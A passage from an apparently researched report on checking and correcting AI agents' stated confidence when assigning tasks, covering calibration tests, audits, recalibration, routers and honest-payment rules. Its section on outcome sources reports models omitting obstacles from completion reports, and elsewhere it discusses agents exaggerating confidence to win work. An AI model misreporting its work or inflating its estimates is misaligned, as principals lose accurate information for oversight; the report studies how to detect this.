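Even better estimators need a lot of data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, fewer than 500 samples could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 points, and detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000. Wang proves that the error in an ECE estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes eight times as many. If the evaluator can choose which confidence levels to check, four times as many are enough. The overall gap needs fewer tasks because it is a single number, while ECE depends on a whole curve. A principal with a few hundred outcomes per agent can therefore learn a lot from the overall gap and the diagram, but small differences in ECE are too unreliable for ranking agents.

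### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates exactly into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose an agent states p for a group of tasks and completes a share q of them. Its average Brier score on the group is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the variation in outcomes that remains within the group. Let w be the group's share of all tasks and ȳ the agent's base rate. Averaging over the groups gives

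Brier = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a constant forecast at that rate.

The three invented forecasters from the start of the report all have a base rate of 0.6 and therefore an uncertainty of 0.24.

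| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Inflated | 0.1125 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.3125 |

The inflated forecaster scores worse only because of its reliability term, which a fitted correction could remove. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts on SWE-bench Pro had a Brier score of 0.77 and an uncertainty term of 0.17, so the reliability term exceeded the resolution term by 0.60.

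Chance inflates estimates of resolution as well as reliability. If an agent's true success rate is 60% in each of ten bins, its true resolution is zero, but with ten tasks per bin the estimate will average about 0.02, half the resolution of the sorting forecaster, whose forecasts were useful. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) provides standard errors for all three parts of the decomposition and for their bias-corrected versions, though the correction makes the estimates more variable.

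A principal might also want to score forecasts with more than two outcomes, such as finished, partly finished and failed. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to any finite number of outcomes and to every score that is best, on average, only when the forecaster states its true belief.

### Errors that cancel across task types

All of these methods can miss errors that depend on the type of task. Suppose an agent states an 80% chance of success for every task, completes 95% of its Python tasks and 65% of its database tasks, and receives equal numbers of both. Its overall gap is zero, its point in the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and its reliability term is zero. A principal relying on its forecasts would still give it too many database tasks and too few Python tasks.

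Pooling an agent's results on easy and hard tasks can hide calibration errors, because models' confidence changes little with difficulty. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), four language models recommended products from three catalogues and rated their confidence. All four were underconfident on MovieLens, a film catalogue where they hallucinated less than 3% of the time. They were overconfident on a catalogue of Amazon toys, where their hallucination rates were 49% to 61%. Pooling these two catalogues would have hidden part of both errors.

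Testing each type of task separately leaves less data for each test and increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 types, each tested at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated agent would fail one test on average. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests prevents this, but detecting a true success rate of 0.75 when the agent states 0.90 then takes about 72 tasks of each type instead of 40.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) examines a single test that uses task features, such as length or programming language, to look for patterns in the difference between outcome and forecast. In simulations with an error of 0.05 that could not be detected from the confidence scores alone, the test found it 13% of the time with 100 tasks, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. When the error could be detected from the scores alone, a test that ignored the features found it 68% of the time with 500 tasks, compared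 with 56% for the test that used them. A principal therefore has to decide in advance which differences between tasks it considers likely.

### Seeing only the winners' results

Agents whose reports are accurate on average can look overconfident when the principal picks the one that reports the highest chance of success and sees only that agent's result. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose two agents each have a 0.7 chance of success on every task, and each states 0.6 or 0.8 at random. Their reports average 0.7, which matches their true success rate. But at least one of them states 0.8 three times in four, so the winning report averages 0.75, five points above the rate at which winners succeed. The effect also lowers winning cost estimates. If each agent's true cost is 10 and each states 8 or 12 at random, the lower estimate averages 9.

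In this example, the reports are noise, and a long enough unselected log would show that tasks given 0.8 succeed only 70% of the time. But the winner's curse can also affect agents that are calibrated at every probability they state. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success for either agent, and half are hard, with a 0.5 chance. Each agent independently judges the difficulty correctly three times in four. If a task looks easy to an agent, it states the correct forecast, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and if the task looks hard, it states the correct forecast of 0.6.

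| Reports | Share of tasks | Winning report | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 31.25% | 0.8 | 86% |
| One 0.8, one 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.8 | 70% |
| Both 0.6 | 31.25% | 0.6 | 54% |

Winning reports average 0.74, but winners succeed 70% of the time. When the agents disagree, the losing report is evidence that the task is hard, and the winner did not have that report when it made its forecast. The overestimate comes from how the principal chose the winner, so it would be a mistake to mark the winner down as a poor forecaster.

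To predict how many assigned tasks will succeed, the principal should use the record of winning bids. To judge an agent's forecasts, or to fit a correction to apply before comparing bids, the principal also needs to know how the agent would have done on the tasks it lost.

### Random checks and weights

The most direct solution is to assign a small share of tasks at random, regardless of what the agents report. This produces an unselected sample of each agent's forecasts, including those of agents that usually bid too low to win. In the earlier example of agents A and B, whose true surpluses were 50 and 60, choosing at random lowers the average surplus by 5 compared with always choosing B, so doing it for 10% of tasks lowers the average by 0.5 per task. However, the sample grows slowly. With five agents and 1,000 tasks, a 10% share gives each agent only 20 results, half the number needed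 to detect a 15-point gap at 0.90.

The principal can instead audit losing forecasts by paying a losing agent to attempt the task as well. This allows a direct comparison between agents on the same task, but it requires a full extra attempt.

A principal that randomises can also use its whole log by weighting each result by the inverse of the probability of observing it. Suppose that in the first example it gives the task to the higher bidder 90% of the time and to the lower bidder 10% of the time, and tosses a coin for ties. Agent A's results then get a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 when A was the higher bidder, 1/0.1 = 10 when it was the lower bidder, and 1/0.5 = 2 when the bids tied.

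| A states | B states | Chance that A gets the task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 |

A's stated probability over the tasks it receives averages 0.74 unweighted and 0.70 weighted. The weighted average matches A's success rate. Weighting also adds noise, because the few results with a weight of 10 have a large influence. If the higher bidder always wins, the chance in the last row is zero and no weight can replace the missing results.

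The audit probabilities must therefore be known and above zero, but they can vary. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the probability of an audit depend on everything observed so far, including earlier results, but not on the outcome still to be revealed. A principal may audit an agent more often after a run of failures, but it may not audit a result because someone who has seen it finds it suspicious and then record the audit as random. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) proves that a simple average of the results of selective audits can give the wrong answer no matter how many audits there are.

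When checks are scarce, using them on the least confident agents can be worse than checking at random. Tommasi and colleagues (July 2026) examined when this happens. The forecasts on SWE-bench Pro provide an example. A principal that could check only two agents' work, and chose the least confident, would have checked Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Their attempts failed 69% of the time on average. Random checks across all three would have found failures 72% of the time, and checks on Gemini 3 Pro alone 78%.

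Even within one agent's work, confidence may not distinguish failures from successes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers to research questions a confidence between 90% and 100%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range. *Does confidence gating work?*, a small study of 2,004 decisions by two older models, found confidence useful for choosing which answers to check on question-answering tests but of little value on SWE-bench Verified.

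Confidence can still make random checks more efficient if the principal uses it only to group tasks and then samples at random within each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which the model answered correctly. When 200 checks were divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points. Dividing the checks equally gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because many of them went to the few answers with low confidence. Checking 200 answers at random without grouping would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation reduced the error slightly, and equal allocation increased it by more.

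### Changes over time

A principal that watches its log will want to test it repeatedly, but an ordinary test is valid only if the number of tasks is fixed in advance. A principal that runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a calibrated agent's record has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting until a fixed date avoids this but can miss errors that cancel out over time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check an updated model after a year. If the model errs in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six, the year's record may look fine.

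Their solution uses e-values, which work like a series of fair bets against the claim that the forecasts are calibrated. The principal starts with a stake of 1. For an agent that states r, it picks an alternative chance s and multiplies the stake by s/r if the agent succeeds and by (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it fails. If r is correct, the expected multiplier is

r × s/r + (1 − r) × (1 − s)/(1 − r) = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the principal looks. It can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the stake passes 20.

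Suppose an agent states 0.90 for every task and the principal bets on 0.75. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.83 and each failure by 2.5. After 27 successes and 9 failures, a starting stake of 1 has grown to about 28, so the principal can reject the agent's claim. If the true chance is 0.75, rejection takes between 35 and 40 tasks on average. But if the true chance is 0.85, the same bet tends to shrink the stake and may never detect the error. Betting on 0.85 would work, but it would take about 245 tasks. Since an average of e-values is also an e-value, the principal can divide its stake among several alternatives instead of guessing one.

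A long good record makes such a test slow to detect a change. After 100 tasks on which the estimate of 0.90 was right, the stake in the example will typically have fallen below 0.001. If the agent's true chance of success then drops to 0.75, the stake will need more than 100 further tasks to reach 20. A common remedy is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, a limit of 20 no longer keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5%, so the principal needs a higher limit. A limit of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tasks between false alarms, and the test then detects the drop to 0.75 in about 75 tasks or slightly more. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) also recommends plotting e-values over time to find periods to examine more closely.

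When the principal knows that a model has been replaced, it should start a new record without waiting for a test to detect the change, because the old success rate and calibration error may no longer apply. The same goes for a new scaffold, as GPT-5.2's results in MarketBench showed. The log should therefore include the model version, scaffold and reasoning effort for every forecast. The old record can still serve as a starting point if the principal gives it little weight, for example by counting 200 old tasks as 20. An agent with no record needs another source of evidence, such as tests with known answers.

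Gradual change also limits how long a record stays useful. Wang calculates this period by dividing the calibration error a principal can tolerate by the rate at which the error changes. If the principal can tolerate three points and the error grows by one point a month, a check is out of date after three months. An agent that receives ten tasks a month would produce only 30 results in that time, fewer than the 40 needed to detect a 15-point gap.

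### Where the outcomes come from

The methods above all require knowing whether each task succeeded, and an agent's own completion reports are not adequate evidence of this. If those reports counted as outcomes, an agent that forecast 100% every time and always reported success would have a perfect Brier score of 0. Honest agents also make mistakes in these reports, since an agent that misunderstood the task at the start may still misunderstand it at the end. Agents can also leave problems out of their reports. In two tests described in "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), OpenAI found that the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

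Automatic logs are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks records by who could have altered them. Automatic logging removes the agent's control over the record, and signatures with outside witnesses prevent the agent's operator from changing it later. However, an accurate log of commands does not show whether the result was correct. Evidence of correctness usually comes from test suites, people, and other language models acting as judges.

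Errors in these labels bias measured calibration, and more data cannot remove the bias. Suppose an agent correctly states a 0.9 chance of success, and the tests reject 10% of its correct results and accept 5% of its wrong ones. The logged success rate will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 81.5%, so the agent looks overconfident by 8.5 points. A principal that knows both error rates can recover the true rate: (0.815 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.9. The audit of SWE-bench Pro showed that a test suite's error rates can be high and that its users may not learn of them until later.

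Language-model judges are cheap, but their error rates vary with the agent being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared old and new versions of agents on SWE-bench. Correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates measured on the old version made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases. Intervals based on the verdicts alone contained the true difference between versions only 80% of the time. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically and advises against using a judge's error rates for one agent to correct its verdicts on another. The principal should check a random sample of each agent's results with a better method.

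The human-checked sample can then correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 800 of an agent's 1,000 results, and a person checks a random 100 of the 1,000. The person finds 12 that the judge wrongly passed and 2 that it wrongly failed, so the judge passed a net 10 too many in 100. The corrected success rate is 80% − 10% = 70%. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* uses this kind of estimate, weighting each correction according to the probability that the result was checked.

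A better judge adds more to the sample. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 80 tasks labelled by running the tests gave an interval 14.9 points wide for the difference between two versions. Adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the interval to 14.2 points when the method weighted them by their accuracy, and widened it to 19.8 points when it did not. Running the tests on nine more tasks would have narrowed the interval about as much as the weighted verdicts did.

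Wang argues that a judge without access to true outcomes, however capable, cannot measure calibration. A calibrated agent and a badly calibrated one could have identical records of tasks, answers and stated probabilities, so a method that uses only those records must give both the same score. The argument holds in the worst case, but it assumes that an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right. A judge that can run a patch or check a proof line by line can often tell whether the answer is right.

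Judges that gather such evidence cost more. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. The verifier makes dozens of calls per task, costs about ten times as much as a judge that reads the record once, and gives no verdict where the recording contains no evidence. Leaving those tasks out of the log would bring back the selection problem, because an agent's success rate may differ on tasks that leave little evidence. The principal can have a person judge a random sample of them and weight the results to account for the sampling.

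Judges that grade individual steps are a poor substitute for a check of the final result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 attempts to find the files that a repair would have to change. Judges systematically changed which step they blamed for a failure when they could see the later steps of the attempt. Comparing the result with the list of files that needed changing gave a definite answer for every attempt.

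## Correcting stated confidence before assigning the task

Agora, the auction system described earlier, recalibrates each model's stated confidence before comparing bids. Zhou and colleagues tested it with and without this correction.

### How a correction changes the winner

The simplest correction is Platt scaling, the method that nearly removed the calibration error in GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews. If an agent states r, the corrected probability is

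σ(a × logit(r) + b)

where logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the result back into a probability. The principal chooses a and b to fit the agent's past results. A negative b lowers every forecast. Suppose the records give a = 1 for two agents, with b = −2.1 for agent A, which is very overconfident, and b = −0.12 for agent B.

| | A states | A corrected | B states | B corrected |
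|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Task 2 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Correcting the stated forecasts changes the winner of both tasks from A to B, but keeps A's forecasts for its own two tasks in the same order. The correction must differ between agents to change the winner. If the principal applied the same increasing function to every forecast, A would still have the higher number on both tasks.

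Binning replaces a forecast with the agent's success rate on past tasks that it gave a similar forecast. If an agent completed 28 of the 40 tasks for which it forecast at least a 0.9 chance of success, every new forecast in that range becomes 0.70. Binning can correct any pattern of overconfidence or underconfidence, but it needs enough results in each bin, and it makes all forecasts within a bin equal.

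A principal can also fit a separate correction for each type of task, which can improve discrimination. The agent described earlier states 80% for every task but completes 95% of its Python tasks and 65% of its database tasks. Correcting by type replaces the 80% with those two rates and raises the agent's AUROC over both types from 0.50 to 0.73. All of that improvement comes from the agent's record, since its stated confidence was the same for every task.

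### Agora's pipeline

Agora's planner first splits a question into at most four steps and merges steps that depend closely on each other. For each resulting part, the system prompts every eligible model to return only a number between 0 and 1. In the version for programming tasks, the prompt includes the header of the function the model would write and up to 800 characters of description.

The first correction combines a curve with binning:

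p₀ = bin(σ(w_g × φ(r) + b_g))

Here r is the stated confidence, φ(r) is a numerical representation of it, and g is the task's group, which the system finds by comparing the task's text with clusters of earlier tasks. w_g and b_g are that group's constants, and "bin" is the binning step. Zhou and colleagues fitted this correction in advance on public benchmarks of mathematics, programming, common sense and visual reasoning. They label the constants only by task group, but presumably fitted them separately for each model, since applying the same correction to every model would rarely change which model wins the task.

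The second correction is optional and learns during use:

p = σ(α × logit(p₀) + δ)

With α = 1 and δ = 0, it changes nothing. After each result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the system adjusts both constants by a small step of size η in the direction that would have made the forecast better:

α ← α − η × (p − y) × logit(p₀)
δ ← δ − η × (p − y)

With η = 0.1, one failure after a forecast of 0.80 lowers the next forecast of 0.80 to 0.76, and one success raises it to 0.81. If the model succeeds four times in five, these changes cancel out on average.

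Each part then goes to the model with the highest score:

score = p^γ − β × C

C = w_p × min((c_in + c_out) / c_ref, 1) + w_l × min(L_ref / l, 1)

C is a cost between 0 and 1. The model's prices for input and output tokens are c_in and c_out, its speed in tokens per second is l, and c_ref and L_ref are a reference price and speed. The weights w_p and w_l set the importance of price and speed, and β sets the importance of C. C does not include a forecast of how many tokens the model will use, so it can be inaccurate in the same way as a comparison of list prices.

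The exponent γ, which is between 0 and 1, shrinks differences between high probabilities. With γ = 0.5, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.95 end up 0.02 apart, while 0.60 and 0.50 end up 0.07 apart. This makes the system more likely to choose a cheaper model when both forecasts are high, although a model that succeeds 95% of the time fails five times as often as one that succeeds 99% of the time. In the main experiments β was only 0.001, so cost mattered only in near-ties and the exponent hardly affected the choice.

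### What the correction achieved

All six models that Zhou and colleagues examined were overconfident, and the correction lowered the ECE of each. The ECE of xAI's Grok 4.1 fell from 0.222 to 0.023, but that of Qwen3-VL, which also reads images, fell only from 0.182 to 0.100.

The table shows how this affected the percentage of correct answers. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, SciCode consists of scientific programming problems, SPIQA of questions about figures in research papers, and MathVision of mathematics problems with images. For SPIQA, an answer counts as correct if a judge model scored it 0.8 or higher.

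| | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SciCode | SPIQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 89.5 | 68.1 | 44.2 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| Random assignment | 76.7 | 66.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 50.0 |
| Auction, uncorrected | 90.0 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Auction, corrected | 93.3 | 71.9 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 55.3 |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On SciCode and MathVision, it did no better than assigning the work at random. With the correction, it beat the best single model on all five.

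Some of these gains are weaker evidence than they look. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, planning alone brought the strong model to 90.0%, so the corrected auction solved only one more problem. On MMLU-Pro, planning alone reached 70.0%. The 71.9% in the table matches a version whose online correction learned from the true answers, which was meant to show the most that online correction could achieve. Without that feedback, Agora scored 70.7%, which is 14 more correct answers out of 2,000 than planning alone and could easily be chance.

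The gain was largest on SPIQA, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' different strengths. Grok found the right figure 85.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Qwen3-VL, but Qwen3-VL gave excellent answers more often. Agora gave Grok 81% of the retrieval steps and Qwen3-VL about a third of the reasoning steps. Always sending retrieval to Grok might have achieved much of the same gain, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

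The correction helped least on SciCode, where it only brought the auction level with the best single model. The data used to fit the correction included competition programming but no scientific code. It included closer matches for other benchmarks: earlier AIME problems, questions from MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and another part of SPIQA. Agora's gains may therefore depend on having past results from very similar tasks.

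The auction's advantage also shrank when cost counted for more. On MathVision, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the share of work going to Grok, the cheaper model, from 21.5% to 78.5%, and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%. Judging by the two models' separate scores, sending a random 78.5% of the problems to Grok would have given an accuracy of about 50.9%, so the confidence reports contributed almost nothing at that setting.

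Agora makes no payments, so its models have nothing to gain by exaggerating. If agents profited from winning work, the correction could encourage exaggeration. In the earlier example, it lowers A's stated 0.95 to 0.70 and its stated 0.85 to 0.41, so A would do better by always stating 0.95. Refitting the curve would eventually lower the corrected value for 0.95 to A's average success rate, but the principal could no longer tell A's easier tasks from its harder ones.

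### Judging the plan instead of the number

A principal could also ask each agent how it would do the task and judge the answer. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested this with four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each agent writes a short plan s, and the system computes a cost and a value from it:

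cost = w_c × price × length of s
value = w_h × H(s) + Σ w_j × γ_j(s)

The price is per million tokens, and the plan's length serves as a forecast of how long the work will be. H(s) is the plan's average entropy, which measures how unpredictable its words were to the model that wrote it. Alazraki and colleagues include it because earlier studies linked higher entropy to more informative reasoning. Each γ_j(s) is a score from 0 to 5 that agent j gives the plan, and every agent scores every plan, including its own. The weights w come from a set of training tasks. The task goes to the agent with the lowest cost minus value, which then carries out its plan.

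In a second round, agents cheaper than the provisional winner see winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and may revise their own. The system records which plans won but not whether they led to a correct result, so the agents could in principle learn to write plans that score well but don't work.

The test used 753 tasks that take people up to an hour, half research questions and half programming. The table includes only the most accurate of the four conventional routers in the comparison.

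| | Research: correct | Price per million tokens | Programming: correct | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Best conventional router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Plan auction, one round | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Plan auction, with revision | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

Accuracy rose in the second round, so the revised plans were better at solving the task as well as at winning. The whole auction used less than 1% of the total computation, far below the share some models used to forecast their token use in the experiment by Bai, Huang and colleagues. The auction used a smaller share because a plan is short and the agents did not explore the task before writing it.

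Alazraki and colleagues found that the largest agent sometimes answered from memory without using its tools, or skipped simple checks, and that its plans already showed these habits. A single confidence number would not reveal them. Other agents can also use the plan to judge the bid, and removing either the self-assessment or some of the judges made the results worse.

However, the auction's score is not a probability, so a principal cannot check its calibration or use it to decide whether a task is worth attempting. The cost formula would also reward an agent for writing a shorter plan, whatever the work ended up costing. The main results come from one family of fairly small models, with only preliminary tests on others. Nobody has compared plans against corrected confidence as bids on the same tasks and agents, so it is unclear which works better.

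### Routers that do not ask

The learned routers mentioned earlier choose a model without using self-reports. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best five differed by 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was always among the leaders. Even the best router was 10 to 30 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one.

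Routers seem to learn mainly which models are good at which kinds of question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which tested ten methods with 33 models on 21 datasets.

| Assignment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
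| Oracle | 91.6 |

The best router did slightly worse than a fixed table listing one model for each dataset. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found something similar with 14 current models and 294 questions. The best single model got 29 questions wrong that some other model got right in two separate runs. Choosing models from a table with one model for each of seven task types gave correct answers to 21 of them. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

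*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White et al., 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5 at the same average cost, and the weakest was 10.5 points behind. Part of the explanation, which also applies to self-reports, is that a strong model has less of an advantage on very hard questions because both models usually fail. Suppose a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d). A strong model with θ = 1 then beats a weak one with θ = −1 by 46 points at d = 0 but by only 10 points at d = 3. When a cheap agent reports low confidence, the principal therefore also needs to know how likely an expensive agent is to succeed before paying for it.

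Most of this evidence concerns single questions. For longer tasks, the description may reveal too little, since similar bug reports can lead to a one-line fix or a large rewrite. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap coding agent took three steps before a small trained model decided whether it should continue or a stronger agent should start again. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap agent, reading the three steps raised the router's score from 0.63 to 0.78, where 1 means the stronger agent's success rate at the cheap agent's cost. A principal could similarly let agents explore a task briefly before they bid, if the extra cost is worth it.

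Routers can also forecast cost. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) run each question through a small model without generating any text, and use the model's internal activity to predict how likely each candidate is to succeed and how long its answer will be. On eight of nine datasets, this cut costs by 9% to 33% compared with assuming that each candidate writes an answer of its median length. Most of the saving remained with only 20 labelled examples. The tests covered single answers, not tasks that use tools.

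*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it answers, instead of asking the model for an estimate. On AIME 2025, a router using these predictions matched the best model's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost. An agent's developer could compute such estimates, but an outside principal usually has no access to the model's internals.

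### What a self-report adds to the record

A principal can test whether it is worth asking agents for their confidence by fitting two predictors of success to its log. Both use the task type and each agent's past results, and the second also uses the agent's stated confidence. If the second is no better at predicting success on new tasks, the stated confidence adds nothing to the prediction, even if it predicts success well on its own.

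*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added models' stated confidence to a predictor based on the course of their reasoning, and the gain varied widely. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, the addition raised the AUROC by 0.112. For Gemini on a medical test, it raised the AUROC by only 0.002, even though stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself. Both models had already worked on the questions, so these results may not carry over to bids.

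Agora's closest test of correcting stated confidence before assignment used MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several facts. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple correction to 200 examples and tested it on 500 others, using the dataset's division of each question into parts. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 44.1 |
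| Random assignment | 50.4 |
| Auction, uncorrected | 51.4 |
| Router using the most similar past question | 54.1 |
| Auction, corrected | 54.3 |

Random assignment accounts for more than half of the improvement over the best single model, probably because dividing the questions helped whichever model answered. The corrected auction performed almost the same as the router, which uses no self-reports from the models. The experiment did not combine the two, so it doesn't show whether adding stated confidence would have improved a router that already used the models' past results.

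Confidence helps with choosing between agents only if it reflects differences between them. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks of some type. Each is more confident than usual on half of the tasks, and completes 80% of that half and 60% of the other. If one agent's confidence is independent of the other's, assigning each task to the more confident agent raises the success rate to 75%. If they are always confident about the same tasks, the rate stays at 70%. Each agent's calibration and AUROC are the same in both cases.

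Lu and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called concordance. It is the percentage of the time that the router gave the higher score to the correct model, across all pairs where one model answered a question correctly and the other did not. Guessing gives 50%. On one of their benchmarks, with nine models, the routers reached only 64% to 67%. A principal that sometimes has two agents attempt the same task can calculate concordance for their corrected self-reports and compare it with a router's.

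Self-reports would be most useful for unfamiliar kinds of task, but a principal has no past results on those tasks to fit a correction to. In such cases, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the strongest agent by default and switching only if another agent's bid is better by a wide margin.

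## Theory of payments that reward honest estimates

Recalibration leaves an agent's reason to exaggerate in place, but payments can remove it by making honest reports earn the agent the most on average. This is easier when the principal only wants a forecast than when the report also decides who gets the task.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

An agent believes that it will succeed with probability p and reports r. Its Brier score will be (1 − r)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails, so the score it expects is

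p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at r = p. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score. The same algebra that splits the Brier score into parts shows that the expected score equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so a misreport raises it by the square of the distance between r and p.

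If the principal pays $10 × (1 − Brier score), an agent that believes its chance of success is 0.6 expects $7.60 for stating 0.6, $7.50 for stating 0.7 and $6.70 for stating 0.9. Overstating by 0.1 therefore costs the agent only $0.10 on average, which a modest profit from winning the job can outweigh.

Other plausible scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the agent would expect a penalty of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, this falls as r rises, so an agent that believes 0.6 would do best to report 1.

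### Why a second-price auction fails

When every agent is sure to succeed and only costs differ, a second-price auction gives agents no reason to misstate their costs. The agent with the lowest stated cost gets the task and is paid the second-lowest stated cost. As in the simulated auctions described earlier, an agent's stated cost affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it does.

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) shows that this no longer works when agents also report their own reliability. In the paper's example, three agents could attempt a task that is worth 210 to the principal if finished. An agent's surplus is 210 times its chance of success, minus its cost.

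| Agent | Cost | True chance | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

The natural extension of the second-price rule gives the task to the agent with the highest declared surplus and pays it 210 × r − S, where r is its stated chance of success and S is the highest surplus declared by any other agent. If all three agents are honest, agent 3 wins, receives 189 − 110 = 79 and gains 19. But the winner's payment now depends on its own stated chance. If agent 1 states 1.0, it declares a surplus of 180, wins, and receives 210 − 129 = 81 whether or not it succeeds. It therefore gains 51, even though it fails the task half the time.

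Every agent has the same reason to claim that it is certain to succeed. When all three do, the auction picks the cheapest agent, which is the worst choice in this example.

Paying a fixed price for success and nothing for failure doesn't solve the problem either. An agent with no costs would still state a success probability of 1.0, because it has nothing to lose by being chosen. An earlier version of the paper, *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2002), notes that when agents have no costs, the same is true of any rule under which they never have to pay the principal.

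### Paying by outcome

Porter and colleagues' solution replaces the stated chance in the payment with the actual outcome. The task still goes to the agent with the highest declared surplus, but the winner's payment is

V × y − S

where V is the value of the task and y is the outcome (1 or 0). S is zero if no other agent declares a positive surplus. Losing agents receive nothing.

In the example, agent 3 wins and S is 110. The agent receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected gain after its cost of 60 is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19.

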